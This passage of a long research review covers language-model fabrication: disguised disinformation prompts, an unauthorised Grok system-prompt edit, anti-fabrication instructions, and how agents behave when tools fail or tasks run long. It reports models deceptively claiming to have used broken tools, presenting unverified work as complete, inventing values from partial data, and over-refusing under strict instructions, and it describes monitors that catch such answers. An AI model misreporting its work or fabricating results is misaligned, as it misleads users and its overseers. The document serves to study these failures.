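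The same research group later tested consumer chatbots in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026), using 90 prompts on six topics in November 2025. Some prompts hid the request inside a story. ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini were vulnerable to the disguised requests. The researchers sent these prompts as users of products that the companies themselves had configured, so ChatGPT's result doesn't show that OpenAI's models would now refuse a deceptive operator.

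### A changed prompt in a public chatbot

In May 2025, an edited prompt changed what Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, told users on the social network X. On May 14, it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that Grok spread false information on the subject for several hours. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without permission to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, which violated company policy.

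Nobody counted how many of Grok's answers were affected or how many false claims they contained, so this case has no error rate. The explanation comes from xAI itself, but it is plausible. The same claim appeared in answers to many unrelated questions and disappeared within hours, as one would expect if someone added a line to the system prompt and then removed it. Retraining a model takes longer and rarely has such a narrow effect.

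After the incident, xAI published Grok's system prompts, which makes later changes easier to study. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, applying the prompts xAI had used at different times. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the finding that, by July 11, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left. The newspaper measured political leaning, not accuracy, but the mixed result suggests that operators can't fully predict which answers a prompt edit will change.

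### Telling a model not to make things up

Many operators instruct models not to invent answers. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested such an instruction with Balzac's novels, giving every quiz once with an ordinary prompt and once with the instruction added. Both prompts told the model that if the text did not state an answer, it should give the most logical one the text supported. The second also gave the model a phrase to use when the story did not mention something, prohibited any assumption beyond the text, and ended with "Don't make it up."

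The table shows each model's scores without and with the instruction, averaged over all lengths and positions. The last row covers only GPT-5-mini's longest inputs.

| Model | Facts found | Inferences right | Fabrication avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% → 98.0% | 98.5% → 98.9% | 86.5% → 87.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4% → 98.7% | 93.6% → 94.0% | 86.7% → 91.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% → 78.8% | 58.5% → 58.0% | 83.2% → 82.4% |
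| GPT-5-mini | 96.4% → 90.3% | 95.8% → 92.1% | 74.1% → 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini at 272K tokens | 89.0% → 72.0% | 88.0% → 68.0% | 73.0% → 90.0% |

The instruction hardly affected Gemini or Claude. DeepSeek fabricated about a third less often, with almost no downside. GPT-5-mini's fabrication rate fell from 25.9% to 10.2%, but it also missed more of the facts that were in the text. On the longest inputs, its score dropped 17 points for finding facts and 20 for drawing inferences.

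Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute these losses to wrong refusals, in which the model replied that the story did not mention something when it did. This is likely, since the instruction supplied that exact reply. But the grader gave zero points for both refusals and wrong answers, so we can't tell from the published scores how many of the lost answers were refusals. A human checked 60 of the grades and agreed with 59.

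A low fabrication rate can also be misleading, because a model that refuses every question never invents anything. GPT-5-mini came close to refusing everything in some tests that scattered ten facts through the longest input. With the instruction in place, in three of the nine scattering patterns, it found none of the facts and drew none of the inferences correctly, but got a perfect score for avoiding fabrication. In two of those three patterns, it had found six of the ten facts under the ordinary prompt. Each pattern had only one quiz per prompt, so the exact numbers mean little, but they show why fabrication rates need to be reported with the share of facts found.

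### Better judgement or a higher threshold?

An instruction adds no facts to the model or the document, but it could reduce fabrication by helping the model judge whether the document contains an answer, for example by making it check more carefully, or just by making it require stronger evidence before it answers. Only the stricter requirement would necessarily prevent some correct answers as well.

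Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, offers a way to separate the two. Suppose the model has an internal signal of how well the text supports an answer. The signal is usually stronger when the answer is present, but it varies from question to question, so the signals for present and absent answers form two overlapping bell curves. The model answers whenever the signal is above some threshold. If the curves have the same width, the distance between their centres is

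separation = z(share of facts found) + z(share of fabrications avoided)

where z converts a share into standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(98%) is about 2. Better judgement would increase the separation. A higher threshold would leave the separation unchanged, and would raise one share while lowering the other.

For GPT-5-mini, the separation is 1.80 + 0.65 = 2.4 with the ordinary prompt and 1.30 + 1.27 = 2.6 with the instruction. On its longest inputs, the separation rises from 1.8 to 1.9. For DeepSeek it is 3.6 with both prompts, and for Gemini and Claude it changes by less than 0.1. By this calculation, the instruction raised GPT-5-mini's threshold by about 0.6 standard deviations but did little or nothing to help it tell present facts from absent ones. The same kind of shift reduced DeepSeek's detection of present facts by less because its two curves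 were already further apart.

The calculation is approximate because it treats every missed fact as a refusal, although some were probably wrong answers, and it assumes the signals form bell curves, which they may not. Still, GPT-5-mini's separation stays nearly constant while the two shares used to calculate it each change by up to 17 points, which is hard to explain if the instruction had greatly improved the model's judgement. The reverse seems to have happened in the SimpleQA rerun described in the first section, where a line that made abstaining worthless lowered the same model's threshold for answering.

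Whether a higher threshold is worthwhile depends on how many questions have no answer in the document. If 100 of 1,000 questions about 272K-token inputs had no answer and the rest asked for stated facts, then at the rates in the table, the instruction would prevent 17 fabrications but lose 153 correct answers. If half of the questions had no answer, it would prevent 85 fabrications and lose 85 correct answers. A lawyer searching contracts for a clause that may not exist might accept even the first tradeoff, since a missed clause could be easier to catch than an invented one, but a lawyer who relies on the model to find every relevant clause would not.

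Ebrahimzadeh and Salili expect that a milder instruction, which asks for accuracy without a strict ban, would restore some of the correct answers but also some of the fabrications. They tested only the strict version, which combined the ban with an approved way to abstain, so the approved reply alone might have produced much of DeepSeek's improvement.

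## What does a model say when its tools fail?

A model is more likely to state something false when a tool returns incomplete data than when the tool refuses to return any. In the most direct comparison, four models gave wrong or unsupported answers in 35% of runs with incomplete data and in 16% of runs with a refusal. Without an error message to make the problem obvious, a model may have no sign that a plausible number is wrong.

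### One tool call from request to answer

Suppose a user asks for a company's revenue in the latest quarter. The true figure is $52 million, and the model remembers $45 million from a year earlier. A tool call has four steps:

1. The model writes a request in a fixed format, with the tool's name and details such as the company and the quarter.
2. The software around the model runs the tool, which might search a database of company filings.
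3. The software adds the tool's output to the model's context as text.
4. The model writes its answer or requests another call.

The model has no access to the database itself, only to the returned text. The table shows five ways this can go wrong.

| Failure | Returned text | Honest answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call | None | "I haven't looked it up, but it was $45 million a year ago." | "The latest filing shows $45 million." |
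| Explicit error | "503 Service Unavailable" | "The database is unavailable, so I can't give the latest figure." | "Revenue was $50 million." |
| Empty result | An empty list | "The database has no figure for that quarter." | "Revenue was $50 million." |
| Silent tool failure | $34 million, which covers only two of the three months | "The database gives $34 million, but one month seems to be missing." | "Revenue was $34 million." |
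| Good result ignored | $52 million | "Revenue was $52 million." | "Revenue was $45 million." |

A tool fails silently when it returns a result that looks normal but is wrong, stale or incomplete. In this example, the model extracts the figure correctly from the tool's output and still gives the user a false answer. It can give the honest answer only if something in the output shows that a month is missing.

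A single tool call can also have several faults. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) altered the user's request and the tool's interface, output and runtime environment. The effects of each fault alone did not predict the effects of combined faults.

### Web search on and off

The simplest failure is a missing tool. The first section gave gpt-5-thinking's error rates in biographies with browsing on and off, which OpenAI measured for the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. The table shows the share of wrong claims on the same prompts each time. It adds two older models and two sets of prompts that ask for detailed answers, one about general concepts and one about specific things such as people and places.

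| Model | Concepts, browsing on → off | Specific things, on → off | Biographies, on → off |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.7% → 1.1% | 0.8% → 1.4% | 1.0% → 3.7% |
| o3 | 4.5% → 5.9% | 5.1% → 7.9% | 5.7% → 24.2% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% → 2.3% | 4.1% → 9.6% | 5.1% → 37.7% |

Without browsing, o4-mini's error rate was more than seven times as high on biographies but slightly lower on general concepts. This fits the first section's account of why models make more errors about rarely repeated facts. OpenAI's browsing-off chart doesn't give the number of claims, so we can't tell whether the models also became more cautious and made fewer claims.

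Citations are another weak point for a model that works from memory. According to Asai, a researcher cited by Human Progress, GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong without internet access, about half as many as GPT-4o got wrong.

More recent figures are harder to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) tests factual accuracy only on conversations that users had flagged for errors, and it doesn't report separate results with browsing off. OpenAI published the first section's error rates for real ChatGPT prompts only with browsing on, so they don't allow a comparison either.

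### A search tool that returns errors

A model with browsing turned off can answer from memory without misleading anyone about the source, but if a task requires a search and the search fails, an honest model has to say so. OpenAI tested this by giving models browsing tools that didn't work. It classified a response as deceptive if it misrepresented what the model had done or thought. By that measure, 61% of o3's responses were deceptive, compared with 11% of gpt-5-thinking's. In a similar test, OpenAI asked questions about images that it had removed, and the rates were 87% for o3 and 9% for gpt-5-thinking.

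The improvement probably comes from training aimed at this problem. While training gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI disabled tools or made them return error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish the task. The tests closely resemble that training, so they provide less evidence about failures that produce no error code.

The problem persists in newer models. In some cases that OpenAI reviewed, GPT-5.6 Sol noted in its reasoning that its tools were unavailable, but presented unverified work as complete in its final answer. OpenAI picked these cases because an automated monitor had missed them, so they don't show how often this happens. A later section covers how often models misreport their tool use to real users.

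### Skipped calls and ignored results

A working tool doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the model may not call it or may not use the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 tasks, the model needed a tool, and the tool returned a made-up value that conflicted with the model's likely guess. For example, a tool might give a share price of $247.83 when older training texts suggest about $180. The other 250 tasks were general questions that needed no tool.

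A simple program and two language models classified each response by majority vote. In a clean use, the model called the right tool and reported its result faithfully. In a fabricated output, the model called the tool but added invented details, such as a date the tool had not returned. The table shows the results for seven of the models on the 750 tasks.

| Model | Clean use | Skipped call | Ignored result | Fabricated output |
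|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 79.33% | 19.87% | 0.67% | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.14% | 14.17% | 5.48% | 1.20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.84% | 17.45% | 4.30% | 2.42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.58% | 24.23% | 11.17% | 2.02% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% |

Skipping the tool call was the most common failure for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. The median rates across the 19 models were 19.0% for skipped calls, 2.8% for ignored results and 0.7% for fabricated outputs. Grok-4.3, the best model, misused the result only about 2% of the time after calling a tool. The opposite mistake, calling a tool for a general question, was rare except in the two Llama models, which did it 78% and 98% of the time.

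These rates don't directly measure false statements. Skipped calls include refusals, for example, and ignored results include empty answers. But some skipped calls clearly misled the reader. Two small models that Soni left out of the main ranking, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, made no valid calls at all, yet some of their answers cited a tool by name and gave plausible values. (For mistral-7b, the software that reads tool calls may have been partly responsible.)

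Models ignored tool results most often in finance, even though the finance instructions included the line "the tool return is ground truth" and forbade the model to replace a returned value with a remembered one. By the program's count, which is stricter than the majority vote, the median rate excluding the two Llama models was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered prices compete with the ones the tool returns.

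### Error messages and silent failures

Soni's tools always worked, whereas *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of tool failure. It introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task requires a chain of calls, such as looking up a share price, converting it to euros and emailing the result. The researchers ran every task without faults and then with four kinds of fault, always at a step that the task depended on. The fault either produced an error message or was silent, and was either temporary or permanent.

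To succeed, an agent had to retry after a temporary fault and find another route after a permanent one. If there was no other route, it had to stop and report the problem. The researchers also tested a prompt that warned the model about possible tool failures and told it to check that the returned data made sense. The table shows the success rate without and with the warning.

| Model | No fault | Temporary error | Permanent error | Temporary silent failure | Permanent silent failure |
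|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% → 75.5% | 27.0% → 39.5% | 5.8% → 27.8% | 6.0% → 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% → 65.3% | 30.0% → 42.5% | 6.8% → 43.3% | 9.0% → 34.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 42.3% | 42.5% → 48.5% | 15.5% → 27.8% | 4.8% → 11.3% | 4.8% → 8.3% |

The models handled silent failures correctly much less often than error messages. Zhu and colleagues also measured how often the nine models they tested dealt correctly with a fault, whether or not they completed the rest of the task. With the warning, the models recovered from 81% of temporary errors but 28% of temporary silent failures. For permanent faults, the rates were 38% and 18%. The average gap between error messages and silent failures was 37 percentage points.

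The low recovery rates are surprising because the silent failures were meant to be obvious. A language model generated them under instructions that common sense must be enough to detect each one. Examples included a price of minus $50, Tokyo weather returned for a request about Beijing, and a stated total of ten items with only two listed. A plausible but outdated revenue figure would be harder to detect, so ToolMaze may understate how hard silent failures are to handle.

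Larger models were only slightly better at recovering. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size came with a success rate about 18 points higher on fault-free tasks but a recovery rate only 5 points higher.

The warning might also lead a model to reject good results by making it quicker to doubt its tools, just as GPT-5-mini missed more facts when told not to make things up. Zhu and colleagues describe using the warning only in runs with faults, but their results table lists fault-free scores next to the warning. These scores are close to those without it, but it's unclear whether they measure the warning's effect.

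### Fewer completed tasks, fewer false answers

In *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), agents completed 98.75% of tasks when tools sometimes timed out, 97.5% when tools sometimes returned partial data, and 93.75% when tools sometimes rejected requests for exceeding a rate limit. Partial data, the only silent failure of the three, did less damage than rate limits and slightly more than timeouts.

Out of 80 runs for each type of fault, the agents failed once with timeouts, twice with partial data and five times with rate limits. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The faults affected roughly one call in six, and most tasks took two to five calls, so many runs probably had no fault. The tests used two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

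A more important difference is that Gupta measured success by whether the task was done, for example whether the right meeting was in the calendar, and not by what the agent told the user. Agents sometimes gave up after a rate limit, which counted as a failure even if they reported it honestly.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) separated honest failures from false answers. The researchers gave four models 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and analysed 2,100 runs with planned faults. A language model compared each final answer with the known result. "Fabricated" here covers any wrong or unsupported value that the tested model stated as fact, which is broader than the meaning used so far. The table shows four of the nine kinds of fault.

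| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |

Partial data led to two and a half times as many false answers as denied permission, even though it reduced correct answers much less. In one run, the tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750.

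Models that completed tasks about equally well could differ greatly in how often they misled the user. DeepSeek-V4 was correct in 67.6% of all runs and fabricated in 5.5%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct in 62.9% and fabricated in 19.0%. But even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of the runs with partial data.

Different faults affect different tools, so this table alone can't show that the returned text caused the false answers. Kaynar and colleagues therefore reran 27 of the tasks with the fault always at the same point, changing only what the tool returned. The models fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result, and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. This is the best evidence that a plausible wrong result is itself more dangerous than no result.

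The models rarely treated the bad data as suspect. In 91% of the runs in which a tool returned partial or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once. Repeating it would have returned the same data, but the models could have looked for another source.

### When should a model doubt a surprising result?

ToolFailBench rewards a model for trusting a surprising tool result, while ToolMaze rewards doubt. Soni's finance instructions require the model to report the tool's value even if it seems to contradict common knowledge. One silent failure suggested for ToolMaze is a result that gives Beijing's currency as the Japanese yen, and a model that applied Soni's rule to it would repeat the error.

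Qwen3.6 27B ignored only 0.67% of tool results in ToolFailBench, tied for the lowest rate, but completed fewer than 5% of the ToolMaze tasks with silent failures when it had no warning. A high score on ToolFailBench therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model will notice bad data. One model isn't enough to show that trust in tools caused the low completion rate, especially since models that ignored more tool results may do just as badly on ToolMaze.

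In principle, a model can weigh how often the tool is wrong against how surprising its result is:

odds that the result is wrong = (share of results that are wrong ÷ share that are right) × (chance of this result if the tool is wrong ÷ chance if it is right)

Suppose 1% of a tool's results are wrong, so the first factor is about 0.01. The model remembers revenue of $45 million, and the tool returns $52 million. Revenue changes every quarter, so a working tool could easily return that figure. If a faulty tool is twice as likely to return it, the odds that the result is wrong are about 0.02, and the model should trust it. For yen in Beijing, a faulty tool might be 1,000 times as likely as a working one to give that answer, which makes the odds about 10 to 1 that the result is wrong.

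A model's memory is good evidence about facts that rarely change, but not about prices or revenue, which change often. Some signs of a faulty tool result don't depend on memory, such as the wrong company name, an old date, or a total that doesn't match its parts. The model can also check a second source, but this helps only if that source doesn't have the same fault.

Most of the conflict between the two benchmarks disappears once a model uses such clues, because Soni's values are plausible and most of ToolMaze's faults are not. Neither benchmark tests plausible but wrong values, such as last year's revenue returned without a date. The returned text then contains no clue, and even a careful model will repeat the error unless it checks another source.

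Models notice some problems when they can reason before acting. When Kaynar and colleagues made the models act without writing out their reasoning first, the share of fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 46%. With partial data, the fabrication rate rose from 38% to 52%.

An unsure model can also report the value and add that it looks wrong, which Soni's instructions allow. This works well when a person reads the answer. It is less useful in an automated job, where the next step may use the number and drop the comment. The next section discusses this problem.

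### Checks in the surrounding software

An instruction to be honest helps mainly when the model has already detected a failure. Kaynar and colleagues added a line telling models to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, and from 15% to 6% when the tool denied permission, with almost no loss of correct answers. With partial data, the fabrication rate was 38% without the line and 40% with it.

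The researchers also tested a monitor that combines code with a second, stronger language model. After an error appears, the second model watches for problems and can advise the agent. Before the agent submits its answer, code checks whether the main values appear in any tool output and recalculates simple totals and averages. The second model then checks only whether the answer addresses the original question. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise its answer.

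Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. The code was important to the design. In an earlier version, the second model had to judge for itself whether an answer was fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones.

The monitor was much less effective against partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, it never intervened, because there was no error to trigger it. Recalculating the total doesn't help either, since $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

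Software can detect some of these failures by checking the data before the model reads it. For the revenue question, it could verify that the result covers three months and carries a recent date, and return an error message if it doesn't. The experiment in which Kaynar and colleagues varied the returned text suggests how much such a filter could help, although they did not test one. Replacing misleading partial data with a message that the data was unavailable raised correct answers from 42.0% to 60.5% and reduced fabrication from 35.2% to 16.0%. A real filter would achieve less, because it would miss some faults and because the test tasks always offered another way to get the answer. The benefit would also depend on the model. The message reduced DeepSeek-V4's fabrication rate from 25% to zero, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 37% to 33%.

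## Do errors grow as an agent takes more steps?

An agent that takes more steps is more likely to make at least one mistake, but its error rate per step can rise, fall or stay the same. In a simple adding task, models became less accurate when their earlier answers were wrong, unless they reasoned before answering. Similarly, models from GPT-5 onward still lose about a third of their performance when a user spreads one task over several messages. The evidence that false statements of fact become more common as a conversation continues is weaker, because later questions may be harder.

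### A constant error rate

Suppose each step of a job succeeds with probability p, and a single error ruins the result. If the steps are independent, all n of them succeed with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time:

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing about 693. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore make much longer tasks possible, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Strict standards are still hard to meet, because even at 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless job drops below 99% after about 10 steps.

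The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant throughout the job and that the agent never recovers from an error. Real agents can violate both assumptions.

### What recovery changes

An agent that has put a wrong revenue figure in a draft report may replace it when it later opens the right filing. Suppose that at each step a correct draft becomes wrong with probability q, and the agent repairs a wrong draft with probability c. If w is the share of drafts that are wrong, new errors and repairs eventually balance:

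q × (1 − w) = c × w, so w = q ÷ (q + c)

If each step has a 1% chance of making a correct draft wrong (q = 0.01) and a 20% chance of repairing a wrong one (c = 0.2), about 5% of drafts are wrong in the long run. The share of wrong drafts gets about 90% of the way to that level within ten steps and hardly changes after that. With no repairs, half the drafts would be wrong after 69 steps. If c is only 0.02, the share settles at 33%, so on long jobs the chance of repair can matter as much as the chance of error.

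An agent's chance of recovering from an error depends heavily on feedback. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that software agents often overlook their own mistakes but recover because the environment exposes them, while agents that operate a computer through its screen tend to notice their errors but stay stuck. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), asking a model to correct its reasoning without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve accuracy and can lower it. Planning also affects recovery. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that compared possible sequences of steps recovered from early errors, while agents that chose one step at a time rarely did.

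Agents probably seldom correct their false statements of fact. A wrong date in a report produces no error message, whereas a call to a function that doesn't exist usually produces one when the program runs. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that store an early mistake in a table or hypothesis and reuse it as if it were correct. The final output can then be consistent but wrong, so neither the agent nor the reader has much reason to suspect a mistake.

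### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired many five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers scored each update separately, so a wrong total did not automatically make the next turn count as wrong.

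In the main test, accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. Five of the seven models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. For a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

This decline could have come from the growing context or from the models being influenced by their own mistakes, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. To separate the two, they replaced each model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share was wrong, kept the format the same, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, any loss of accuracy since the first turn had to come from length, and any further loss as they added errors had to come from those errors.

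Accuracy fell both with more turns and with more planted errors in the history. Length hurt larger models less, and Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose. A likely reason is that a language model learns to continue the pattern in its context, and after many wrong totals another wrong total fits the pattern.

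Reasoning models did not show self-conditioning. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards success, may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the model approach each turn separately. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not prevent self-conditioning.

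Sinha and colleagues also found that showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this works because a running total depends only on the previous total and the new word. Asking models to check their earlier work helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled their context sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes in the checks themselves.

In a separate test, the researchers measured the longest list of words, given in a single message, that a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered without reasoning failed beyond about six. If the error rate per step were constant, these results would mean about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and about one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

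### Running totals and statements of fact

The adding task shows that a model's mistakes can cause further mistakes, but we can't use it to predict how many false claims an agent will make. The model always has the information it needs, so it never has to choose between guessing and abstaining. Wrong answers also form an unusually clear pattern for the model to continue, because every turn has the same format, while a research agent's steps are more varied.

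Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in other researchers' records of failed agent runs, by checking whether agents kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimate that something like it occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a shopping test, and 48% on ALFWorld, a test of household tasks. However, an agent could also repeat a mistake because it knew no better approach, and they acknowledge that judging whether individual steps are correct on these tasks is subjective.

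Removing mistakes from the history is also riskier in real work. If an agent writes a wrong figure into a spreadsheet, deleting that step from its context leaves the figure in the spreadsheet, and the agent no longer has a record of how it got there. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that the experiments on self-conditioning had no external environment where an error could persist in this way. It also cites Gumaan's study of small models, in which agents were most likely to repeat a failed call when the failed step had been deleted before they retried.

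### Failure rates that fall during a task

Data on longer tasks seem to show the opposite of self-conditioning. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, records which tasks agents complete, mostly in software or research engineering, and how long each takes a skilled person. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) showed that these results fitted well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a person. He changed his mind in February 2026, after a new analysis found that the failure rate declines as a task goes on.

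If an agent completes half of the tasks of length T, the model behind this analysis predicts

success rate on tasks of length t = 0.5^((t ÷ T)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls over time when k is below 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* gives k values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table applies the formula to agents and people with the same T.

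| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of T | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice T | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times T | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than a constant rate would predict, but worse on short ones. The curve is uncertain at the extremes. Another formula fits the data slightly better and predicts that agents can reach 99% success on tasks 20 times as long.

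An agent's average failure rate per step can fall even if the agent doesn't become more careful as it works. Suppose it has a 1% chance of failing at each step of an easy job and a 10% chance at each step of a hard one, and half the jobs are easy. The average rate is 5.5% at the start, but after 50 steps almost all the jobs that haven't failed are easy, and the rate is about 1.1%. The average could fall even if self-conditioning raised the rate within individual jobs.

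The data also measure whether agents finish tasks, not whether their statements are true. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay based on experience at METR, warns against equating the minutes a task takes a human with the steps it takes an agent. Its other explanations for failure on long tasks include the need for more judgement and poor management of time and computing resources.

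### Unsupported findings in data research

*Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at what agents report. Its benchmark gives an agent a database of hospital records, company accounts or wearable sensor data, but no question to answer. The agent decides what to investigate, writes down an insight after each round and finishes with a report.

The researchers checked 1,850 insights from ten models against everything the agent had seen. In their table, every model had some unsupported insights, with average rates from 0.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 5.7% for Qwen3 Next, although they describe the rate as zero for most models and below 5% for the rest. Only 12 of the 30 combinations of model and database had a rate of zero, and the highest rate was 9%. Each combination had about 60 insights on average, so even one with no unsupported insights could have a true rate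 of nearly 5%.

Liu and colleagues counted only correct facts that the agent could not have derived from the data, so these rates don't measure false statements. For example, agents attributed a financial change to a real acquisition that the data did not mention, or filled in a patient's medication list with common treatments after a query had truncated it. Filling in a list this way could easily produce false statements too, but the count would exclude them.

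The benchmark also provides little evidence about whether errors grow over time. The published rates are not split by round, and Qwen3 Next averaged only 13 to 28 rounds, depending on the database. In a separate analysis of 206 facts that agents failed to establish, insufficient exploration was the most common cause (58%). Agents also misread data, for example by mistaking a downward trend for an upward one.

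### Follow-up questions and invented references

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured false claims over three turns of conversation. They wrote 950 difficult opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a language model wrote the follow-up questions. Except in programming, the tested models had to cite a source for each claim. Another model then looked up the sources and checked whether they existed and supported the claims. It agreed with human checkers on 97% of the references and 88% of the content.

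The error rates were high because the questions often concerned obscure details. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate averaged 60% without web search and 30% with it. In law, research and medicine, the share of wrong claims rose as the conversation continued. But the error rate fell in programming, where the researchers counted responses with at least one invented package or function.

Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to self-conditioning, because the models often repeated wrong references. In the research conversations, 4% to 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model. But they did not report how often correct references reappeared, and a model that keeps discussing the same topic will cite some of the same papers anyway, whether or not the references are correct.

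The follow-up questions could also explain the rise. Fan and colleagues think programming errors became rarer because the conversations narrowed from building something new to fixing one function. A legal conversation might instead become harder as it narrows to an obscure exception. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to correct the first answer in some conversations and ask the same follow-up questions in all of them.

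Reasoning did not stop models from reusing bad references. GPT-5.2 repeated 20% of its wrong references without reasoning (34 of 166) and 12.5% with it (19 of 152). GPT-5 repeated 5% without reasoning and 9% with it. These results may be consistent with those on running totals, because a model can redo a sum from the numbers in its context but can't look up whether a paper exists without web search.

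Two other studies also found lower scores in later turns. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used follow-up questions from real patients, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75 on the opening question to 59 on the second follow-up, then stayed near 60. Here too, the later questions may have been harder. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports that four Qwen models scored 7 to 8 points lower on avoiding fabrication after the second turn than after the first. But the second score covered both turns, so a fabrication in the first turn could lower both scores. If each turn independently had a 10% chance of containing a fabrication, 19% of conversations would contain one after two turns, even though the error rate per turn had not changed.

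Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* by reusing questions from medical benchmarks. Across 17 models, presenting the possible answers over several turns instead of all at once reduced both accuracy and how often models kept abstaining when offered a wrong answer, by up to 30% on average. Models that had first abstained sometimes accepted wrong suggestions about as readily as right ones. The models were responding to new suggestions as well as to their own earlier answers, so this is evidence about conversations in general rather than self-conditioning.

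### One task split over several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) kept the task fixed and changed only how the user presented it. The study divided 600 instructions into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one per message. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asked how long it would take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later gave the number of snowballs and how fast they melted.

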